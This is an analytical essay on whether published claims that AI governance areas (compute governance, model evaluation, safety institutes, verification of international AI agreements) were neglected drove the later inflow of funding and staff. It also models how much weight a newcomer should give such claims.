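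He advised individuals to prepare for the most important decisions about AI, which they could do by building credibility in government or industry beforehand. He guessed that these decisions would fall in a period of 2 to 15 years, most likely starting between 2025 and 2060, and that officials in the US and China, leading AI companies and a few chip companies would make many of them. This is close to what one would recommend based on Kingdon's account, but ChatGPT came out the next year, leaving little time to act on the advice.

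### What the money did next

Governance funding was already growing when Muehlhauser wrote. Open Philanthropy listed 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that were made at least partly for AI governance. It estimated that 22 of them had gone almost entirely to governance, and 14 of those 22 date from 2020. Spending therefore picked up before anyone published a claim that compute or evaluations were neglected.

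No published total seems to cover governance alone for the years since. Some individual grants give an idea of the scale:

| Recipient | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Policy Fellowship | $2.9 million | 2022 cohort |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | At least $9.7 million | 2023 to June 2025 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $6 million | One gift, after July 2024 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million | Two years from April 2025 |

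The amount for the Centre for the Governance of AI is the sum of the grants listed in Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* and a later grant listed in Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025), and it may miss others. Jason Matheny, RAND's president and the founder of CSET, could spend the $6 million as he chose, and Open Philanthropy records that he gave it to the centre.

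Muehlhauser's second bottleneck seems to have eased, since Open Philanthropy has a better idea of what it wants to fund than it did in 2021. In 2024, its governance team was able to list six subjects in its first request for proposals.

Spending on AI as a whole then rose very fast. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Some policy grants may fall outside these totals. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, whom Britain's AI Safety Institute recruited in 2024.

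Most of this money came too late to explain how the three areas filled up. By the end of 2024, evaluation was already crowded, the export controls were two years old and seven governments had set up institutes or similar bodies. Berger admitted that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly. It put about $50 million into technical safety research in 2024, and he said that it was "playing catchup", partly because a search for a senior outside hire had failed. Open Philanthropy recognised early that protecting AI models from theft was important, but for years no one on its staff was clearly responsible for that area. It believed the area needed more work and had the money, but did little until it could assign someone to it.

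AI governance is still short of people, although it no longer lacks clear goals. Coefficient Giving said in 2026 that a lack of staff time was the main thing preventing it from doing more, and that there were more promising projects than people to work on them.

### Fellows in Washington

Open Philanthropy responded to the shortage most directly by training people itself. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* offered placements of 6 or 12 months in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, due to start in early or mid-2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Fifteen fellows took part, working on AI or biosecurity. Five went to government offices, including two in the Senate and one in the Defense Department, and ten went to think tanks and other non-profits such as CSET and CSIS.

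The cohort cost about $191,000 per fellow, including the programme's running costs. At that price, $1 billion would pay for more than 5,000 fellows.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit with ties to Open Philanthropy, runs a fellowship that had placed more than 80 people since 2022, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy. It was training another 35 for 2026, its largest cohort so far, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. By the summer, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. McAleese's count of non-technical AI safety staff rose by about 390 between 2022 and 2025, so even if all 80 fellows had worked on AI and stayed, they would equal only about a fifth of that increase. Many would not appear in his count, since he did not list congressional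 offices.

Headcount probably understates their importance. An adviser to a senator on the right committee can influence a bill in a way that a tenth researcher at a think tank can't. Horizon's critics also see such positions as influential. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress, six with Democrats, and others in government departments, and that the law allows a non-profit to pay such fellows' salaries. One critic in the article called this a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their views. Its founder told the Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, that government struggles to play its part because it lacks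 talent and independent expertise.

Congress had other sources of technical help. TechCongress, an older programme with a broader remit, placed 15 technologists there in 2026, its 16th cohort according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. Some members would have had an adviser on AI even if nobody had worried about catastrophe.

### Tasks and customers

Evaluation grew faster than compute governance partly because more people could do the work. A software engineer can design tests for AI without learning how to design a chip or how a bill becomes law. Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, organised expert engineers to do this for Britain's institute. MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, added to the supply of people by training more than 100 a year. Open Philanthropy also spent roughly $25 million in 2024 on better tests for AI agents, and the American and British governments,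 OpenAI and Anthropic were soon using some of the results.

Compute governance had no equivalent, because so much of its technical work needs hardware specialists.

Customers also mattered more in evaluation, because company policies and then EU law called for tests. Export controls create paid work too, but much of it goes to lawyers and compliance staff at exporters, who would not usually consider themselves part of AI governance. The institutes needed no customers because governments funded them directly.

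### Causes compared

In the table below, "strong" means that the cause came before the inflow and that a particular person, grant, contract or rule connects the two. "Weak" means that the timing fits but the connection is missing, or that the cause explains only a small part of the inflow.

| Cause | Compute governance | Frontier model evaluation | AI safety institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public shock | Weak (the main controls came first) | Strong (governments soon wanted tests) | Strong (a new British body in five months) |
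| State rivalry | Strong (the main reason for the controls) | No evidence | Weak (some talk of "sovereign" capabilities) |
| Philanthropic money | Strong (CSET and later IAPS) | Strong (Apollo, METR, agent benchmarks) | Weak (public money paid for them) |
| People trained in advance | Strong (CSET staff had joined the government) | Weak (few applicants in 2022) | Strong (senior recruits from existing safety teams) |
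| Tasks easy to start | No evidence | Strong (tests that engineers could write) | Weak (outside engineers wrote some tests) |
| Paid demand | Weak (mostly compliance work) | Strong (company policies, then EU law) | Weak (only the European office has duties in law) |

No cause is strong in all three columns, but the shock, the money and the trained people are each strong in two. The most debatable entry is the shock's effect on evaluation, because Barnes's team had tested GPT-4 before its release and would have kept testing models anyway. The argument for "strong" is that the shock helped create Britain's institute, which soon became a paying customer of Apollo.

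State rivalry deserves more weight than a count of "strong" entries suggests. It produced the most durable rules in any of the three areas, and did so without the public shock. In *Looking through a policy window*, Schiff also used Kingdon's framework to analyse 63 AI strategy documents that the US government issued between 2016 and 2020, and found minimal attention to events or indicators that pointed to social and ethical problems. A government with those priorities was much more likely to act on chips than on safety testing.

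### Did the claims of neglect cause the inflow?

The people who called these areas neglected wanted others to join, and others did. The question is whether they joined because of the calls.

The best evidence that perceived neglect attracted money comes from the early grants. Coefficient Giving chooses causes partly for being neglected, and Berger says that it started funding AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists did. It funded CSET, whose people then carried their ideas about chips into the White House. It also paid to place fellows in Washington before ChatGPT and helped Apollo start. Coefficient Giving has a strict standard for benefit per dollar, so it would probably have spent the money elsewhere if it had not believed these subjects were neglected. But this belief was a private judgement inside one organisation, which came before the public claims about compute and evaluations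 and did not depend on them.

There is little evidence that public claims of neglect drove the inflows. Barnes's appeal brought few applications, Heim's forum posts had no apparent part in the export controls, and no such claim preceded the institutes. The timing also suggests another cause, since most of the new organisations and jobs appeared after ChatGPT, when news coverage alone gave people a reason to consider working on AI.

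Governments had their own reasons to act throughout. The US was already restricting Chinese access to chips in April 2018, before CSET existed. The EU proposed its AI law before the shock, and the UK wanted growth. If every safety-minded researcher had chosen another career, export controls and an EU law on AI would very likely still exist today, and the UK would probably have some kind of AI taskforce. It is less likely that the taskforce would have turned to testing for catastrophic risks within five months, or that companies would have written policies around tests for dangerous capabilities, because a few people had to have thought of those things already.

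So the claims of neglect probably caused only a small part of the inflow of people. The early group that shared the belief behind those claims seems to have influenced what newcomers worked on more than how many came. But much of the evidence for that influence comes from members of the group and their funders. Berger, for example, called Open Philanthropy's early view of AI and its investments in the field "very prescient in hindsight". He may be right, but he isn't the best judge of his own organization's foresight.

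Monthly application numbers, which METR, MATS and Horizon presumably have, could settle some of this. A rise after Barnes's advertisements of September 2022 but before ChatGPT's release at the end of November would suggest that the calls helped, while a jump in early 2023 would suggest that ChatGPT caused most of the inflow. Surveys could also ask people in the field what first made them consider it, though memories of such decisions are unreliable.

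The fellowships allow a cleaner test, because Horizon could compare applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, who were presumably much alike. If most of the rejected applicants now work in AI policy too, the fellowship mainly helped people who would have entered the field anyway. Fifteen fellows would be too few, but several cohorts might be enough to detect a large difference.

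The best evidence about government decisions would be the drafts and memos behind the October 2022 export controls and the change in Britain's taskforce between April and September 2023. They might show who first proposed each step and whether officials already had the same idea, as Nunn's and Lugar's staff did in 1991. Governments usually keep such papers closed for years, but Horizon could start its comparison now.

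## How much weight does a current claim of neglect deserve?

A student who read Beth Barnes's appeal for evaluators in September 2022 and then did a three-year PhD would have graduated in late 2025. By then at least four outside organisations were testing frontier models. Barnes's description was accurate in 2022, but the student needed to know how crowded the field would be after the PhD. Anyone who reads a claim of neglect today has the same problem, because the area may have grown by the time they can do useful work in it.

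### The people who arrive first

In the logarithmic model, one more person adds about k/N, where N is the number already working in the area. Suppose that N grows by a fraction g each year and that a newcomer needs T years to become useful. If k stays the same, the newcomer's marginal value on arrival, as a share of what it would be today, is

1 ÷ (1 + g)^T

Suppose a field has 10 people and a newcomer needs three years to start contributing. (These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real area.) If the field grows 30% a year, it will have 10 × 1.3^3 ≈ 22 people by then, and the newcomer will add about 46% of what they would add today. If it doubles every year, it will have 80 people, and the newcomer will add 12.5% of what they would add today.

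Someone who thinks the two growth rates equally likely should expect

(0.5 × 46%) + (0.5 × 12.5%) ≈ 29%

Most of the expected value comes from the case where few others join. Averaging the headcounts instead gives 51 people and a figure of about 20%, which is too pessimistic.

The length of the training matters as much as the growth rate. In 2025, a record 74 people took part in the three-month, full-time fellowships at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. A three-month delay reduces a newcomer's marginal value by only about 6% if the field grows 30% a year, and by 16% if it doubles every year. So a person who needs only a short course can mostly rely on a recent claim of neglect. Anyone starting a PhD today will find those 74 fellows, among others, already working in the field when they finish.

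Growth also continues after a newcomer arrives. Suppose one field has 10 people and doubles every year, while another has 40 and has stopped growing. A person who could start today would add four times as much in the smaller field. After two years the fields are the same size, and after three the first has twice as many people as the second. For someone planning to stay ten years, the growth rates matter far more than which field is smaller now.

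### When the need grows too

So far k has stayed fixed, but the amount of useful work can also change. A new law may require tests that nobody has designed, or companies may release more models. The same percentage increase in staff then does more good than before. If the need grows by a fraction h each year, the newcomer's marginal value becomes

(1 + h)^T ÷ (1 + g)^T

of today's. If the need doubles every year while staff grow 30%, the result after three years is 8 ÷ 2.2, or about 3.6 times today's value. The other combinations, again as illustrations, are:

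| Marginal value after three years | Need stays the same | Need grows 30% a year | Need doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff grow 30% a year | 46% | 100% | 364% |
| Staff double every year | 12.5% | 27% | 100% |

The statement "10 people work on this" is compatible with every figure in the table, the highest of which is 29 times the lowest. A headcount without information about growth is therefore a weak guide for someone who needs years of training.

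Grants that donors have already announced, open vacancies and places on training programmes are better guides to staff numbers over the next few years than past growth, because growth rates change quickly. METR's staff at least quadrupled in about a year and a half, then grew by roughly 19% a year. Estimates of past growth also vary widely. McAleese's counts give annual growth of 18%, 30% or 71%, depending on which figures one compares. At those rates, the marginal value of someone who joins in three years would be 61%, 46% or 20% of that of someone who joins today.

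Growth in the need is harder to measure. It makes more sense to count the tasks that somebody now has to do than to use growth in compute. The count could be based on the models a law covers or the data centres an inspector would have to visit. Heim entered the field after noticing that training compute was doubling every six months, a 64-fold increase in three years. The need didn't necessarily grow 64-fold, because a method that works on one large training run may work on a larger one with little extra effort.

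Laws can suddenly increase the need for research by depending on methods that don't exist yet. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared official documents from the European Union, the United States and China with what researchers could do. The EU and the US required developers to notify officials about very large models, but there was no method to check whether somebody was training one. The rules also depended on reliable tests for many kinds of risk, but for a wide range of risks no tests existed.

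Governments can also end the need for work in an area. When President Trump revoked the American reporting requirement in January 2025, people were no longer needed to help enforce it.

Staff and need often grow together. ChatGPT drew people towards evaluation and also made companies and governments want more tests, so the 364% and the 12.5% in the table are both less likely than if staff and need grew independently. But more work does not always mean more for a newcomer to do. Evaluators now have more models to test but are short of time and access, which additional staff can't supply.

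### Does it pay to be early?

Under the logarithmic model, an hour of work in 2020 differs in value from an hour in 2026 only if the number of other people working in the area has changed. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that timing can matter much more than this. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done too soon is worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, and that early work of other kinds could be worth ten times as much as the same work done late.

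The argument for waiting, which Ord called "nearsightedness", is that someone might spend a decade on one risk and then learn that another was more important, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. They could have achieved more by working later, with better information and better tools.

Ord gave four reasons to work early. Correcting a movement's direction helps more the sooner it happens. Training and other lasting improvements pay off for longer when made early. Early work can bring in more workers, and he guessed that an hour of movement building could lead to a hundred extra hours later. Some research also has what he called serial depth, meaning each stage has to wait for the one before, so adding people at the end doesn't speed it up much. He was least sure about this last reason, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of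 years at most.

The three areas support Ord's point about direction. Companies later promised to run the kind of test Barnes's team had started with, and many adopted the type of policy METR had prototyped. A tenth team doing the same tests in 2026 can't have that influence. The record on growth is more mixed. Barnes's appeals brought few applicants, but CSET and the early safety teams trained people whom governments later hired.

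There is also evidence that people who call an area neglected can fail to foresee how it will develop. Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal ruled out the privileged access that today's institutes rely on, so someone who spent 2022 building tools for that proposal might have had to start again.

The discount for long training still applies despite Ord's argument, because only people who can start soon can set the direction of a young field. If early work is worth ten times as much as later work, that more than makes up for the field growing eightfold in three years, but someone who spends those three years training joins after the growth and misses the early start. Ord's advice also depended on its date. Surveyed experts at the time put a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI at 2040 or 2050, and he recommended about a decade of general preparation before most of the specialist research.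 That decade is over, so by his own schedule there is now less reason to put off direct work.

### Thin parts of crowded areas

Another reason not to discount heavily is that an area can be crowded overall and still have parts with hardly anyone in them. Suppose 80 people work in an area but only 5 of them work on a part with a tenth of the area's total k. A newcomer to that part adds

(k ÷ 10) ÷ 5 = k ÷ 50

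while the model's average for the whole area is k ÷ 80. The thin part is the better choice even though it has only a tenth of the importance.

The record strongly supports the claim that an area can fill up and still have neglected parts. Evaluation is still short of people who can design the hardest tests, and chip export rules are short of enforcers. But people can find a gap in any area by defining it narrowly enough, and the real gaps tend to exist because the work requires rare skills, so a claim of neglect is of little use to someone without them.

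### Old claims, recruiters and dead ends

Claims of neglect stay online long after they stop being true. A reader who found only Heim's 2021 post on compute trends would choose between areas based on a gap that Heim has since helped to close. In a field that doubles in size every year, a claim of neglect deserves half as much weight a year after it was made.

Many of these claims also come from people who are hiring or raising money, as Barnes and Apollo Research were. But METR and Apollo both later reported that recruitment had become easier, which they would have had little reason to say if they were trying to exaggerate a shortage. The people who work on a small subject are usually the ones who know how many others do. So a claimant's interest is a reason to look for a number and a second source, but not to ignore the claim.

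The most serious reason to discount a claim of neglect is that the area may be empty because little can be done there. This lowers k, and counting the people who work there won't detect it. Mind-reading technology, for example, doesn't yet work well enough for anyone to govern it. Lack of demand can have the same effect. Evaluation filled up partly because company policies and laws created customers for it, but no comparable customer appeared for studies of AI in China's nuclear command.

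### Six questions to ask

These arguments suggest six questions about any claim of neglect:

1. When did the person make the claim? If it is more than a year old, look for a newer count.
2. Whom did they count, and did they leave out people who do the same work under another name or for another reason? It also helps to know whether the person was recruiting.
3. What funding have donors or governments already announced? Most of it will turn into staff within a year or two.
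4. How long would this particular newcomer need to become useful?
5. Is the amount of useful work growing faster or slower than the staff?
6. Why is the area empty? The best answers are that others have overlooked it or lack the skills for it.

The answer to the fourth question depends on the reader, so the same claim can be good advice for an engineer but bad for a first-year student.

### Heim's call for work on verification

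On 1 June 2025, Heim asked the engineers at a Washington conference to do more work on verification, which means checking that companies or countries follow AI rules. (*Technical Innovations for AI Policy* (2025) gives the dates of the conference.) Domestically, he said, "we just kind of trust" what AI companies report. Internationally, he thought countries would need verification before they could agree on anything, as they had in the Cold War. He hoped to see more work on it within a year or two.

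A month later Heim co-wrote a long working paper on how such checks could work, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). It considers only uses of thousands of AI chips for several months. It divides the problem into two tasks for inspectors, confirming that the work a developer declares is what its chips did and confirming that the developer has no undeclared work or hidden data centres.

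To check declared work, a developer could record what it gave a model and what came out. Inspectors would rerun a random sample on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. Even a small sample can be effective. If inspectors rerun 1% of the recorded pieces and a developer has falsified 200 of them, the chance of missing all 200 is

0.99^200 ≈ 13%

so the inspectors have an 87% chance of catching at least one. In practice, chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, since adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. An honest developer might therefore seem to be cheating. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a Harvard researcher has presented a prototype that deals with this problem.

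Inspectors could look for undeclared work by adding up chip time. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available over 30 days. If power meters showed that the chips were busy throughout, but the declared work needed only 5 million chip-hours, the developer would have to explain the other 2.2 million.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use external devices that either read the data passing between chips or measure things such as power consumption. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These three could begin fairly soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff. A determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers have made substantial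 progress.

### Who was working on it by late 2026

Heim gave no headcount for verification. The only one available is from Tom Milton, who estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026) that about 15 engineers in the world worked on it full time. He knew of fewer than a dozen projects, and fewer than three had more than five full-time staff. Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that builds verification technology, and admits that he is "talking our own book". His article asks the British government to support such work.

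Milton's figure of 15 seems to cover only people building technology for international agreements. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended the AViD workshop on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. About 40 people went to a more specialised workshop on preparing for international agreements, according to a forum post, *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. Its writer, who was also recruiting, called the field "still tiny" and short of talent and money. Most attendees at such events probably have other jobs, which would make these numbers consistent with Milton's.

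Interest in technical AI policy as a whole may not have grown much. Heim spoke to 200 or 300 people in 2025, and *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026) reports that over 200 attended the second conference the following March. Many sessions there shared the theme that the tools for governing AI were not keeping pace with the technology.

The number of research papers has grown faster than the number of engineers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) and the paper by Baker and colleagues all came out in June or July 2025, so other people were already working on the subject when Heim called for more. A year later, *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, listed six papers the institute was presenting at a single workshop on technical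 AI governance. One examines whether developers could avoid compute rules by spreading training across many places. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes beyond chips and examines how governments could check that people were obeying limits on research itself.

### Money and training time

Milton estimates that people had spent less than £15 million on verification technology for international coordination, possibly as little as £5 million. At the 80,000 Hours rate of $100,000 a year per worker, and assuming three years of spending at $1.30 to the pound, that would fund roughly 22 to 65 workers. The area therefore looks up to four times as crowded when measured by spending as by Milton's headcount, though much of the spending may have been on equipment.

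Money and people look likely to enter international verification faster. By May 2026 Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND, where Heim worked, were all hiring engineers to build prototypes. The workshop's organisers offered small research grants, and Coefficient Giving was running an incubator for people who wanted to start organisations or join existing ones. The £10 million project that Milton wants from the British government would alone equal at least two thirds of all spending on the field so far. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes an £11 million British fund, announced in September 2025, for new ways of checking AI systems. The fund is not specifically for international verification, but some of the same skills apply.

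If full-time staff double every year, an engineer who becomes useful after six months will have about 71% of the marginal value they would have today, while a student who needs three years will have 12.5%. The forum post about the 40-person workshop lists a need for specialists in programmable chips, data-centre networks, cryptography and hardware security. People already in these jobs could probably start within months. Heim's call is already out of date for a student starting from nothing, unless the need grows a great deal.

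### Is there anything to verify?

Demand from people in the industry has grown. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype that would show which model produced a given output. This technology also has commercial uses that could bring the area income without a treaty, since customers may want proof that they are getting the model they paid for, and auditors need to know that a company is running the version they tested.

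Governments have been less interested. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary expected talks with China in November to cover methods of testing models and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Countries can do both without inspecting each other's data centres. When they met, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement included this. The two countries still have no agreed rule that an inspector could check.

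Technical difficulty partly explains why there are so few engineers, but it doesn't make verification impossible. *Verification for International AI Governance* made pessimistic assumptions and still found that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances, some of them with existing hardware. Milton blames a first-mover problem and the bystander effect, in which everyone assumes that somebody else will act. He points out that prominent researchers were calling for this technology as early as 2020. Six years of such calls had produced about 15 full-time engineers, which is evidence against a rapid inflow and makes the lack of a customer a more convincing explanation than a lack of awareness.

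People in the field disagree about whether working verification technology would create demand from governments. Some at the workshop of about 40 thought it could, because governments often justify racing ahead by saying they couldn't trust a rival to stop. Others thought governments were pursuing AI because they expected the benefits to exceed the risks, and that verification alone would not change their minds. If the second group is right, k could stay near zero for years and then rise very quickly after a crisis.

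That possibility is the best argument for starting now, and the argument relies on Ord's idea of serial depth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that some of the research takes a long time however many people do it, so work has to begin early. Nuclear inspection offers a precedent. Milton describes how Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to test whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. For AI, engineers would have to build verification devices, let experts attack them, fix the weaknesses and then persuade rival governments to trust the result. These steps would have to happen in order, even if a thousand people were hired after a crisis.

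By late November 2026 the area had also begun to include Chinese researchers. The forum post had called a treaty-oriented verification community in mainland China "essentially nonexistent". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, has several Chinese scholars among its authors. It examines possible cooperation between the two countries and says that verification methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

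Heim's call was still largely valid eighteen months later, though more for some work than others. Another overview of how verification might work would add little to the several that now exist. But there are very few working prototypes, and even fewer people with the experience to attack one as a hostile government would. An engineer who can do that should give the call a lot of weight, provided they accept a real chance that no government will want the result in time. In the domestic half of Heim's request, efforts to place people inside companies have moved faster than work on devices. The embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September 2026 can check some of what a company says just by being there, and that work is open to people who have never designed a chip.
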